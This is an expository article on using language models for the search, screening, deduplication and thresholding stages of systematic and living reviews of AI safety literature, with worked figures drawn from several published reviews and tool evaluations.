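# Using language models to screen, extract and continuously update reviews of AI safety research

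## What a systematic review requires and why AI safety literature is hard to review

A systematic review is a literature review whose authors decide on their question, search and rules for including studies in advance, and report all three so that others can repeat the work. The method matured in medicine, where doctors and regulators needed defensible answers to questions such as whether a drug works. Researchers in software engineering and other fields later adapted it.

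AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The work ranges from testing whether a chatbot will help with a dangerous request to analyzing the computations inside a model. Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have multiplied in recent years. Since 2023, review authors in many fields have used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of their reviews. How much these models can help depends on what each stage of a review requires and on how well AI safety literature fits a procedure developed around clinical trials.

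### The stages of a review

Cochrane (2024), an international organisation that reviews health research, sets out the stages of a systematic review in its *Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*. An example from AI safety is *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviews research on whether benchmark scores and safety metrics measure what they are supposed to measure.

Reviewers start with a question and write a protocol that states which studies are eligible, where to search, which facts to record and how to settle disagreements. Writing the protocol before seeing any results leaves less room to pick convenient ones. In the Handbook's chapter *Collecting data*, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) note that one study often reports several results for the same outcome, on different scales or at different times, and that the numbers can vary widely depending on which result is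 chosen.

Reviewers run the searches set out in the protocol and collect the resulting records. A record is one search result, usually a title and an abstract, before anyone has decided whether to include the work it describes. Ulurmak and Kurban searched eleven sources with five families of queries and collected 2,734 records. They removed 527 duplicates, which left 2,207 to screen.

Screening means deciding which records meet the inclusion rules. Reviewers first read titles and abstracts to make a shorter list of papers that might qualify, then read those papers in full to produce the final set of included studies and a list of exclusions with reasons. Ulurmak and Kurban sent doubtful records forward to the second pass so that no paper was excluded because of an ambiguous abstract. They read 389 studies at full-text or source level, kept 373 and excluded 16, which leaves 1,818 of their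 1,834 exclusions based on a title and abstract alone. By contrast, Scherbakov, Hubig and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of Large Language Models as a tool in literature reviews*, excluded 128 of the 300 papers that reached their full-text stage. When the first pass does nearly all the selecting, its mistakes matter more, because nobody rechecks the records it wrongly excludes, while the second pass can still remove papers it wrongly kept.

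Reviewers traditionally work in pairs. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, and recommends, but does not require, the same for the first pass. The second person catches slips and reduces the influence of the first person's preferences about which studies to include. Scherbakov and colleagues, who work in biomedical informatics, cite an estimate that a single screener can miss as many as 13% of relevant publications and a pair as many as 3%. These figures probably don't apply unchanged to AI safety, where inclusion rules rely on terms that researchers use loosely, because two reviewers who misread a term in the same way will make the same mistake.

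Data extraction produces a table of the same facts about each included paper, such as the models tested, the sample size and the main result. Extractors record these facts on a form. Li and colleagues advise using closed questions with options such as "not reported", testing the form on a few papers, and supporting any answer that needs judgement with a direct quotation from the source. This evidence quote lets a second person check the answer without rereading the whole paper.

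Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, because these data directly affect a review's conclusions, and considers the same practice highly desirable for descriptive facts. Li and colleagues report one investigation that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 medical reviews, and another that found substantial errors in at least 7 of 27. They also cite a comparison in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor with a second person checking. They call this evidence indirect, and it is fairly old. But extraction errors are seldom caught later, because peer reviewers and readers rarely go back to the source papers.

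In quality appraisal, the reviewer decides how far to trust each study by examining its methods and judging its risk of bias, which is the chance that the design or reporting pushed the result in one direction. For randomised trials, Cochrane has a standard tool with fixed items, including how the researchers assigned participants to groups and whether outcome data are missing. Ulurmak and Kurban had no such standard to apply across their material. They labelled each study high, moderate or low confidence, and describe the labels as aids to comparison rather than formal grades.

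In the synthesis, reviewers combine the extracted facts and the appraisals into an answer. If the studies measured the same thing in comparable ways, the reviewers can pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis, which gives one estimate with a margin of error. Otherwise they compare the findings in prose.

The last stage is the update, which covers work that has appeared since the last search and produces either a new version of the review or a statement that nothing has changed. Authors neglect this stage most often. In its guidance on living systematic reviews, Cochrane (2019) acknowledges that its reviews often take more than twelve months to complete and that authors seldom update them.

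### Living reviews, annual surveys and curated lists

A living review is a systematic review that its authors update on a stated schedule or trigger as new work appears. In Cochrane's version, the authors search the core databases every month, and the protocol also states how often they look for new evidence and what prompts them to add it to the review. Screening, extraction and appraisal are the same as in any other systematic review. Cochrane therefore treats "living" as a way of updating a review rather than a separate kind of review, and a review can enter and leave that mode.

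Cochrane recommends maintaining a living review only where the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves the answer uncertain, and new studies are likely to change the conclusions. Many questions in AI safety would meet all three criteria. Staffing is harder, because the team needs two or more people free to screen every month for as long as it maintains the review.

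The field also has an annual survey, but each edition is largely new work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the third in the series, and its authors say that they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the material. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, they redraw the categories to suit each year's research. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, which the authors attribute both to growth in the field and to searching harder. Readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from each. If the search and inclusion rules stayed fixed, the difference between editions would be evidence of how the field had changed.

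A curated list has no review question. Corm's *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Corm had Claude, Anthropic's language model, find about 350 papers, then gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude then read and tagged the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database helps people find papers and datasets but does not show what the papers jointly establish, and Corm warns that it favours work connected to the starting set.

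Some projects fall in between. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 published frameworks. Its maintainers call it a living database, and *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) lists four numbered releases since August 2024, at intervals of four, four and eight months. Anyone who cites the database can therefore say which release they used, which most lists don't allow.

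### Why AI safety literature fits the procedure badly

Much AI safety research never appears in a journal. Researchers post preprints, papers released before or without peer review, on servers such as arXiv. They also publish on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. AI companies release research reports and system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. A search limited to journal databases misses most of this work, but including all of these sources brings in material that varies widely in quality.

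Ulurmak and Kurban tracked 24 such documents separately, kept 11 of them for context, and excluded all 24 from the count of 373 studies. They reason that a system card is authoritative about the testing a developer says it did, but is not independent evidence that one model is safer than another. The separation is sensible, but a company's own document may be the only account of a test on the newest models, so a strict review contains the least evidence about the systems readers most want to know about.

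Medical reviewers can also use trial registers, where researchers list studies they have planned or started. Reviewers can search these registers for unpublished trials and use the registration numbers to link different reports of the same trial. AI safety has no such general register, so reviewers can hardly tell how many experiments went unpublished or whether those experiments differ from the published ones.

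Inconsistent vocabulary makes AI safety literature hard to search. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine tag articles with subject headings from a controlled list, so a reviewer can search for a concept whatever words a paper uses. Nobody does this for AI safety. Slattery and colleagues observe that people writing about AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. The Shallow Review ran into both difficulties. It searched for "AI alignment" and also for "steerability", because some academics prefer the latter term, and it had to filter out papers on sequence indexing that its search for "alignment" had caught.

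One result may also exist in several versions. An experiment can appear as a forum post, then as a preprint that goes through revisions, then as a conference paper, with a summary on the laboratory's website. Cochrane's rule is that the unit of a review is the study, not the report, because counting two reports of one study as two studies gives its finding double weight. Ulurmak and Kurban matched records by DOI (a permanent identifier), then by preprint or conference identifier, then by title, first author and year. They merged companion papers under the most complete version and preferred a peer-reviewed one where the substance was the same. This kind of matching finds exact copies more easily than different versions of the same paper, because a preprint and its published form often have different identifiers and sometimes different titles. Discarding the older version unread is also risky,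 since it may contain details of method that the final paper leaves out.

AI safety studies are hard to record on a single form because their designs differ. Reviewers extracting data from medical studies can usually rely on four headings: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Ulurmak and Kurban needed different facts for different kinds of study. For an attack on a model's safeguards, they recorded the target model, the attacker's level of access, the number of attempts allowed and the person or program that judged success. For a defence, they wanted both the gain in robustness and the loss in usefulness. For research on a model's internals, they wanted the exact versions tested and the type of intervention. Attack success rates from two papers may not be comparable if one allowed a single attempt and the other a hundred, so Ulurmak and Kurban did not pool results.

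The same variety limits what AI safety reviewers can borrow from medicine. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), a living review of extraction tools, found that 112 of 117 publications had developed their methods for randomised controlled trials. A tool's success at finding the number of patients in a trial report doesn't show that it can find the attempt limit in a paper on attacks.

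### Language models as classifiers and readers

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large amount of text and writes a response to the text a user gives it. Reviewers use it in two ways. To classify a paper, they give the model the title, the abstract and the inclusion rules, and it returns one label from a fixed set. The same method can assign a paper to a category, such as a type of risk. To extract information, they give the model the whole paper and a list of questions, and it returns the answers. A language model can therefore fill in an extraction form, whereas Li and colleagues, in a chapter last updated in October 2019, noted that most extraction tools of the time highlighted sentences that might contain a fact, which a person then had to record.

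Two AI safety reviews used language models to screen papers. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and its prevention, used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to label 3,087 records "Include" or "Exclude", with instructions to include when uncertain. Four authors then judged the records the model had kept. This kind of check removes papers the model wrongly included but cannot recover relevant ones it excluded. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Claude Sonnet selected 70 of 242 papers, of which the authors kept 50. They report finding nothing useful when they verified the model's exclusions.

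In screening, recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the screener keeps. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. Prevalence is the share of all records that are relevant. Researchers score a model against human decisions about which records are relevant, called reference labels, and these may contain errors.

Screening was among the earliest uses of language models in systematic reviews. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on generative AI in systematic reviews, lists work from 2023 by Wilkins, who screened titles and abstracts with GPT-4, and by Robinson and colleagues, who trained models for the task. By June 2024, experiments covered most stages of a review. Scherbakov and colleagues searched mainly PubMed and Scopus that month and counted how many of 172 studies had tried to automate each stage. Some studies covered more than one.

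| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Searching for publications | 60 |
| Data extraction | 54 |
| Title and abstract screening | 43 |
| Synthesis or summary of evidence | 32 |
| Drafting the text | 22 |
| Full-text screening | 14 |
| Quality and bias assessment | 12 |
| Classification of publications | 10 |

The count needs care because it includes studies of BERT, an older and smaller family of language models, and because Scherbakov and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen studies and extract data. It also has no separate row for updating. A large number of studies on a stage doesn't show that language models do it well. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested tools on meteorological literature and found that they helped to find and read articles but did not synthesise them effectively. Most of the 172 studies were trials of a method, and only 26 were actual reviews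 produced using a language model.

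## Finding the candidate papers

Screening can only choose among the records that a search returns. If 100 relevant papers exist and the search finds 75, a better screening prompt or a newer model can't recover the other 25. The share of relevant papers that reach the review is the share the search finds multiplied by the share the screener keeps. Collecting an irrelevant record does much less harm than missing a relevant one, because the screener can still remove it, so reviewers search broadly and accept that most of what they collect will be irrelevant.

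A review team can write a keyword query, have a language model write one, search by similarity of meaning, follow citations, or use an agent to search the web. These methods miss different papers, which is the main reason to combine them.

### Keyword queries

To build a keyword query, the reviewer breaks the question into concepts and lists the words that authors use for each one. The reviewer then joins the words for each concept with OR and the concepts with AND. The database returns every record that satisfies this Boolean query. Anyone who runs the same query on the same database for the same dates should get much the same records.

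*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering side of training language models with rewards, uses a typical search query. It requires "Large Language Model" or "LLM" in any field of the record, together with "Reinforcement Learning" or one of three related abbreviations. The title must also contain at least one of twelve words, such as "Monitoring", "Failure" or "Reward". The query doesn't require the term "RLOps", because relevant papers may never use it. The title condition keeps the number of results manageable, but it also excludes relevant papers with playful titles that contain none of the twelve words, and such titles are common in machine learning.

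Searches most often miss papers that describe the relevant topic in different words, and even careful searchers miss some. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025) used human-written queries on about 70 medical topics as a baseline. Those queries found 84% of the relevant papers on average, and only about 2% of the records they returned were relevant. Medical searchers reach that level with help from subject headings and from specialist librarians, who can spend weeks on a single query. AI safety has no such headings, and few of its reviews are likely to have a librarian.

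### Queries written by a language model

A language model can draft the search query from the review's title or question, sometimes with an example query or a few known papers. Reviewers can correct the draft and publish it, so others can repeat the search even if the model would write a different query next time. The query still misses the kinds of papers that any keyword query misses, and the model can add errors, such as a condition that nobody asked for or an unclosed bracket that makes the database return nothing.

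Wang and colleagues tested ten models with five prompts on the same medical topics. OpenAI's o1 did best, using a prompt with no example query. It found 65% of the relevant papers, compared with 84% for the human-written queries. The other nine models found between 11% and 44% with the same prompt. About 11% of o1's results were relevant, so its queries were much narrower than the human-written ones. They would suit someone who wants a few useful papers quickly, but they miss too many for a systematic review.

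Checking for faulty queries also matters. Wang and colleagues had the model try again, up to 20 times, when a query was malformed or returned no records. An earlier study by Staudinger and colleagues skipped this check and reported a best recall of only 15% on the same collection.

A more structured procedure did better. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, build each query in steps. The model stated the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, chose the main concepts, listed synonyms and spellings for each, and then assembled the query. The researchers tested the procedure on 81 published medical reviews by measuring recall, the share of a review's included studies that the query found. When the model started from question summaries supplied with the dataset, average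 recall was 62%, and 18 queries found none of the included studies. When it first restated the review's objective from the title and abstract, average recall rose to 87%, and only three queries found none. The paper's abstract reports 90%, but that figure excludes queries with recall below 20%.

I would expect lower recall in AI safety.

 

Nasser and colleagues excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, whereas Ulurmak and Kurban collected 2,734 for their AI safety review, though from eleven sources. The model also worked from the abstract of a finished review, whose wording may reflect the papers the reviewers had already found. Someone starting a new review has no such abstract. In one of the failures the researchers examined, the query used "adults" but the paper used "workers", and such mismatches are probably more common in a field without settled terms. Both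 tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may write better queries.

### Similarity of meaning

Some search systems compare meanings instead of words. A model converts each abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The reviewer supplies a sentence or a known paper, and the system converts it in the same way. It then ranks the papers by closeness, often using the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

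cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A similarity score near 1 means that the two texts are close in meaning by the model's measure. A search for "alignment" can therefore find a paper on "steerability" even if nobody has listed the two words as synonyms.

An embedding search returns a ranked list with no natural end, so the reviewer has to pick a cut-off and will miss any relevant paper below it. Papers in which safety is a side issue are especially likely to fall below the cut-off, because the embedding mostly reflects a paper's main subject. An example is a paper on a new training method that includes one experiment on harmful requests.

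There is little direct evidence on how much these systems miss. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of tools for keeping medical guidelines current, reports a test of SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine that analyses the meaning of sentences. SemRep had a precision of 88% but a recall of 40%, which makes it more useful for filtering papers than for finding them all. It doesn't rank papers by embeddings, so these figures suggest at most that systems that do could also miss many papers.

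Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative*, propose doing without a search query. They had a language model assess a month of PubMed records to identify randomised trials, and compared the results with those of Cochrane's standard search filter. AI safety reviewers could try the same with a month of machine-learning preprints, but they would have to pay for the model to read every record, and it is harder to judge whether a paper is about AI safety than whether it reports a randomised trial.

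### Following citations

Citation searching starts from a few papers the reviewer already knows to be relevant, called seeds. A backward search collects the papers that the seeds cite, and a forward search collects the papers that cite the seeds. Neither search depends on the papers' wording.

*BibliZap* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that automates citation searching. It follows citations in both directions, then repeats the search from every paper it has found. Each paper's score is the total number of times it appears across the two rounds, and the reviewer reads the highest-scoring papers first.

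The researchers tested the tool on 66 reviews from leading medical journals. The reviews' own PubMed queries found an average of 75% of the included studies that PubMed lists, and the researchers gave the tool the studies these queries found as seeds. Reading the tool's top 500 results raised average recall to 91%, and reading its full output raised it to 97%. The full output added a median of 6,450 records to screen and three included studies per review, while the top 500 added a median of two included studies. Stopping at 500 makes sense for most teams, unless screening takes so little effort that thousands of extra records hardly matter.

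A review can also start with only a few seed papers. The tool found 75% of the included studies from one relevant paper and 90% from three.

Citation searching misses papers that have no links to the seeds or are too new for the index to have recorded their references. It also misses work outside the index, which is a bigger problem in AI safety than in medicine. Bentegeac and colleagues rely on Lens.org, an index of scholarly records, and many forum posts are unlikely to appear there. Corm's database of safety papers also grew from a starting set through citations and has the same weakness.

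### Agents that search the web

A search agent, often sold as "deep research", takes a topic in plain language and returns a report with references. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the common design as a loop in which the agent plans a search, retrieves and reads sources, updates its plan, and finally writes up what it found. The reviewer doesn't need to know the field's vocabulary in advance, because the agent can pick up new terms as it reads.

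In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the literature seven commercial agents find. They listed the 3,815 papers classified in 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, then gave each survey's topic to the agents. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the listed papers. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8%, and the other four less than 7% each.

Short reference lists explain part of o3's low recall. It named about 35 papers per survey, while the experts' lists averaged 53, so it could have found only about two-thirds of them even if every choice had been right. But longer lists didn't help much. In a re-test with three newer agents, recall ranged from 20.9% to 25.1%. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest recall and named 171 papers per survey, but only 8% of those were on the experts' lists.

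Of the search tests, this one is closest to AI safety, because its surveys cover machine learning. It doesn't measure systematic searching, since survey authors choose what to cite and an agent gets no credit for finding a relevant paper they left out. Still, an agent that misses three-quarters of the papers experts chose can't be a review's only search. The results are also hard to reproduce. Over three runs, o3's recall averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, so two reviewers who give an agent the same topic may get different papers. An agent makes more sense as a late check for papers the other searches missed.

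### Removing duplicates

Several searches will return many of the same papers. Duplicates made up nearly a fifth of the records that Ulurmak and Kurban collected. Removing duplicates before screening saves work, but the team has to match versions of the same paper without merging separate papers.

In easy cases, software can match papers by identifier, or by title after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. Zhang and colleagues matched titles this way to check whether an agent had found the survey it was supposed to reproduce, which happened in 119 of 504 runs.

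When the versions have different titles, reviewers can compare author lists and dates, and follow the links between versions, since a blog post about a paper usually links to it. A language model could also compare two abstracts and suggest whether they describe the same experiment. A person should confirm the match, because a laboratory may publish two similar experiments within months of each other, and wrongly merging them would leave a study out of the review. Grouping the versions under one study is safer than deleting all but one, because a mistaken match can then be undone.

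Duplicates can also distort measured search recall. If the reference list has the preprint's title and the search returns the conference version under a new title, a program that compares titles will count the paper as missed.

### How the Shallow Review collected its papers

The Shallow Review of 2025, by Arb Research, combined most of these methods to cover work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The team collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. Searching by author can catch papers that use none of the three terms, but it favours researchers the team already knew.

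The team also took every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post under the "AI" tag. It added links from several conference and workshop pages and from a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. According to the Shallow Review's methodology page, the team also used link lists kept by Gasteiger, Paleka, Lenz and Zvi. It looked for critiques of each line of research by following citations through Google Scholar and links between LessWrong posts.

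Elsewhere, the same page describes the arXiv search as a scrape for the single word "alignment". That would explain the unwanted papers on sequence indexing, since biologists speak of "aligning" genetic sequences. A search for "AI alignment" probably wouldn't have returned them. The published code is therefore a better starting point than the description for anyone repeating the search.

Arb Research gives several link counts, which measure different things:

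| Number of links | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 300 | Links gathered by hand when the team decided to automate |
| 3,300 | Candidate links in the published data, elsewhere given as "over 3000" |
| More than 2,000 | Papers, organisations and posts in what the team calls the raw scrape |
| About 700 | Links from the raw scrape that made it into the review |
| About 800 | Links in the finished review |

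The team doesn't explain why the raw scrape (700) is smaller than the set of candidates (800). The difference may come from links that people added by hand. None of these figures is a count of studies, because one experiment can have both an arXiv link and a forum link.

A language model then filtered the candidates for relevance and provisionally assigned each to one of the review's research agendas. The team limited the model to one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. Even so, Arb Research reports that this pass had "systematic omissions", and the team went through the links by hand and reclassified them.

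That manual pass covered only the links the model had kept, so it could not restore a paper the model had wrongly dropped. The team describes the filter as conservative, which presumably means the model dropped only links that looked clearly irrelevant. The team also had other ways to recover missing papers. It added many links by hand, asked ten friends in the field to review the draft, and then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. It gives no estimate of how many papers were still missing. Reading a random sample of the rejected links would have shown how often the filter wrongly dropped a paper, though not how many papers the original searches had failed to find.

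## How a language model screens papers

The survey *Guardians and Offenders* used one of the simplest screening designs. GPT-4-turbo labelled 3,087 records and excluded 2,336 of them. The survey's authors read the other 751 in full and kept 372.

Reviewers can vary almost every part of this design. They can ask the model for a probability instead of a label, ask about each inclusion rule separately, combine several models, or train a model on their own decisions. Each choice changes how many relevant papers the screener misses and how many irrelevant ones people have to read.

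### From the protocol to a prompt

People who screen together can settle an unclear rule by talking about it. A model has only the prompt and the meanings it learned in training, so the reviewer has to write down what colleagues would take for granted.

The prompt in *Guardians and Offenders* consists mainly of one relevance criterion, along with the two labels and the rule to include when uncertain. The criterion covers papers on the safety or integrity of large language models, defined as the generation, detection, classification, moderation or jailbreaking of harmful content. Jailbreaking means getting around a model's safeguards with a crafted prompt. The examples of harmful content are toxicity, hate speech, harassment, and offensive or biased language.

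Two invented abstracts show how this works on borderline papers. In one, researchers train a language model to find hate speech in the comments on a football forum. Detecting hate speech is on the list, so "Include" is the natural label, even though the model is only a tool here and the paper isn't about its safety. The label also suits the survey, which covers language models as moderators as well as sources of harm.

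In the other abstract, a bank trains a model on its customer-service transcripts. The model gets better at answering questions about accounts but refuses fewer requests to write phishing emails. Weaker refusals are a safety problem, and most people would call a phishing email harmful content. But the prompt's examples all concern abusive or biased language, and the safety result is a side finding. A screening model that treats the examples as a complete list will answer "Exclude" with no sign of doubt, so the rule about uncertain papers won't apply. The reviewer could fix this by adding to the prompt that harmful content includes help with crime and that side findings count.

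Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, found similar problems when they compared models with human screeners on six software engineering reviews. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry. Two models included papers on testing AI when the reviewers wanted papers on using AI for testing, although the criteria spelled out the difference. In an AI safety review, a model could easily confuse research on making AI safe with research on using AI to make roads safe. Mäntylä and colleagues advise defining each key term, stating what it includes and excludes, and listing cases that almost qualify.

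Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tried this kind of rewriting on seven reviews. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound rules, turned negative rules into positive ones, and looked up vague terms in the original review. They also removed rules that can rarely be applied from an abstract alone, such as the year or venue of publication, which reviewers can check in the database record. Otherwise they kept the original wording to preserve the rules' meaning. Recall rose slightly, but the overall effect was modest, so clear criteria are worth having but won't make up for a poor screener.

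The prompt can also include examples. For one medical review, *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) reports that recall rose from 29% with no examples to 54% with examples chosen to suit each record, while precision fell from 48% to 38%. Reviewers also commonly ask the model for a short reason, which helps them see why it excluded a paper.

Before the full run, the reviewer should test the prompt on a few records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a 28-record test that checked only whether the model processed every record, kept the identifiers and followed the output format. The researchers did not use human decisions to choose between prompts. A reviewer who does choose the prompt that best matches human decisions needs to measure its performance on different records, because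 it will look better than it is on the records used to choose it.

### Setting the threshold

A label alone doesn't show how close the decision was, so some reviewers ask the model for the probability that a record is relevant and choose the cut-off themselves. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool in which the model returns a probability, reasons and supporting passages for each record. The reviewer moves a slider that shows how many records each cut-off would keep.

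The best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a record is relevant, *c* the cost of reading a paper needlessly and *m* the cost of missing a relevant one. Keeping the record wastes a read if the paper turns out to be irrelevant, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Dropping it loses a relevant paper with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pm*. The reviewer should keep the record when

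(1 − *p*)*c* < *pm*

Adding *pc* to both sides gives *c* < *p*(*c* + *m*), and therefore

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If missing a relevant paper is ten times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the threshold for keeping a record is a 1/11 chance that it is relevant, or about 9%. The reviewer should therefore keep some records that are probably irrelevant. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half.

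The formula can also be used to work out what trade-off a given cut-off implies. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) averaged the probabilities from two models, sorted the papers by the result and set the cut-off at 0.90, where the curve of sorted scores began to drop steeply. This kept 569 of 3,233 papers. If the scores were true probabilities, that cut-off would imply that reading an irrelevant paper is nine times as bad as missing a relevant one. Someone who wants a few usable software tools might accept that, but a systematic reviewer would not. The screening still had a recall of 91% against human decisions, presumably because most relevant papers scored very high.

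Scores often aren't true probabilities, however. If they were, about one in five records with a score of 0.2 would be relevant, but the way a model generates scores doesn't guarantee this. Mäntylä and colleagues noticed that models rarely returned 0.5 but fairly often returned 0.3 or 0.7. A reviewer can label a few hundred records, count the relevant ones at each score, and use those counts to set the threshold. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) instead gives the language model an uncertainty estimate from a separate classifier.

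An instruction about how to handle uncertain papers also sets a threshold, but without a number. Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, measured the effect of such wording. They ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with several prompts on 8,323 records from a computer science review, 88 of which were relevant. The last column below shows how many extra irrelevant papers people would have to read for each extra relevant paper, compared with the row above.

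| Prompt | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept | Extra reads per paper gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard when uncertain | 16 | 98 | – |
| Include when uncertain | 8 | 176 | 10 |
| Same, and explain that misses are worse | 6 | 215 | 20 |
| Replace the criteria with "discard only if certain" | 1 | 1,690 | 295 |
| Longer prompt with examples, include when uncertain | 0 | 3,956 | 2,266 |

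If missing a relevant paper is ten times as bad as including an irrelevant one, reversing the rule for uncertain papers is barely worthwhile and the later changes are not. A reviewer who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad would also make the change in the next row. The counts come from one small model on one review, so they won't carry over to AI safety. The comparison is still useful because it shows how many more irrelevant papers a looser prompt includes for each relevant one it recovers.

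### Sending uncertain records to a person

Reviewers can let the model decide some records and have people decide the rest. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review in education, two models screened each record independently. A person then screened the records on which the models disagreed, those marked "Possible" and those with no abstract. Of the 1,484 records that survived this stage, 602 had no abstract. AI safety reviewers would have the same problem with forum posts and system cards, which often lack one. They could give the model the opening paragraphs instead, or leave these records to people.

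A model can also be confident and wrong, so someone has to check a sample of the confident rejections. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a climate science review from 2026, shows why the sample has to be large. The team checked all the low-confidence rejections by hand and ran the model again on the other 2,497. The second run flagged 154 and rejected 2,343. The team then sampled 150 of the papers rejected in the second run, including 60 that the model had rejected with medium confidence. None of the 60 was relevant, but nine looked doubtful enough that the team checked all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and found 12 more relevant papers. This is not surprising, because finding no relevant papers in a sample of 60 is compatible with one in every 20 rejections being wrong.

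*Guardians and Offenders* describes its prompt as favouring recall, but its account of the screening reports no recall figure, and the team verified only the papers that the model kept. They could have estimated recall by checking a random sample of the 2,336 rejected abstracts. Huotala and colleagues cite an average of 89 seconds for a person to screen a record, so checking 150 would have taken less than four hours. If none of the 150 had been relevant, the team could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the rejections, or 47 papers, were relevant. Recall would then be 89% or higher.

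### One question or several

Most reviews have several inclusion and exclusion rules. The reviewer can ask the model for one overall decision, or ask about each rule and let a short program combine the answers. A typical formula is

(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

where IC stands for an inclusion criterion and EC for an exclusion criterion. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend separate questions because models sometimes gave an overall decision that contradicted their answers on the individual rules. Models also combined the rules wrongly. In one review, a paper needed to meet only one of the inclusion criteria, but models sometimes excluded papers that didn't meet them all. Separate answers also show the reviewer which rule excluded a paper, and so which rule to rewrite.

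If a model screens papers by answering a separate question for each criterion, one wrong answer is enough to exclude a relevant paper. If it answers each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 77% of relevant papers get through (0.95⁵). A model that gives one overall decision can weigh doubt about one criterion against clear evidence on the other four.

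Huotala and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,726 software engineering records with eight recent models. When a program computed the decision from the separate answers, recall fell by one to five percentage points for seven models and rose by one point for the eighth. The researchers also reworded the prompt for this test, which may explain some of the difference. A reviewer who wants separate answers without losing recall could ask the model for the probability that a paper meets each rule, and exclude the paper only when one of those probabilities is very low.

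### Combining several models

A reviewer who uses two models has to decide what to do when they disagree, because a split vote has no majority. Under an "any include" rule, the reviewer keeps a record if at least one model votes to include it. With three or more models, the reviewer can also follow the majority or require every model to agree. The table compares these rules for three models that each miss 10% of relevant records and keep 10% of irrelevant ones, assuming their errors are independent.

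| Rule | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any model includes | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Majority includes | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All models include | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The "any include" rule, which keeps a paper if at least one model includes it, suits reviews where missing a relevant paper would be a serious problem, but it also keeps every false inclusion from the loosest model. Mäntylä and colleagues wanted to find studies done in the software industry among 445 papers. A person chose 33. Two models under "any include" would have kept 228, because Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry. Adding a third model and requiring all three to include a paper reduced the number to 43.

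The figures in the table depend on independence. Suppose that one model misses a share *a* of the relevant papers and another misses a share *b*. Under "any include", the review loses only the papers that both miss. If a miss by one model tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same paper, the shares multiply, and two models that each miss 10% jointly miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the joint share is

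*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If two models each miss 10% of the relevant papers (*a* = *b* = 10%) and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, then 5.5% of the relevant papers are missed by both. With ρ = 1, they miss the same papers, so the second model finds none that the first missed.

Models often miss the same papers. Three small models in the test by Joos and colleagues missed 16, 8 and 32 of the 88 relevant papers. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of papers missed by all three would have been about 0.5 (88 × 16/88 × 8/88 × 32/88), but the actual number was six. Combinations of larger models did better in the same test, but the researchers picked the best combination after seeing the results.

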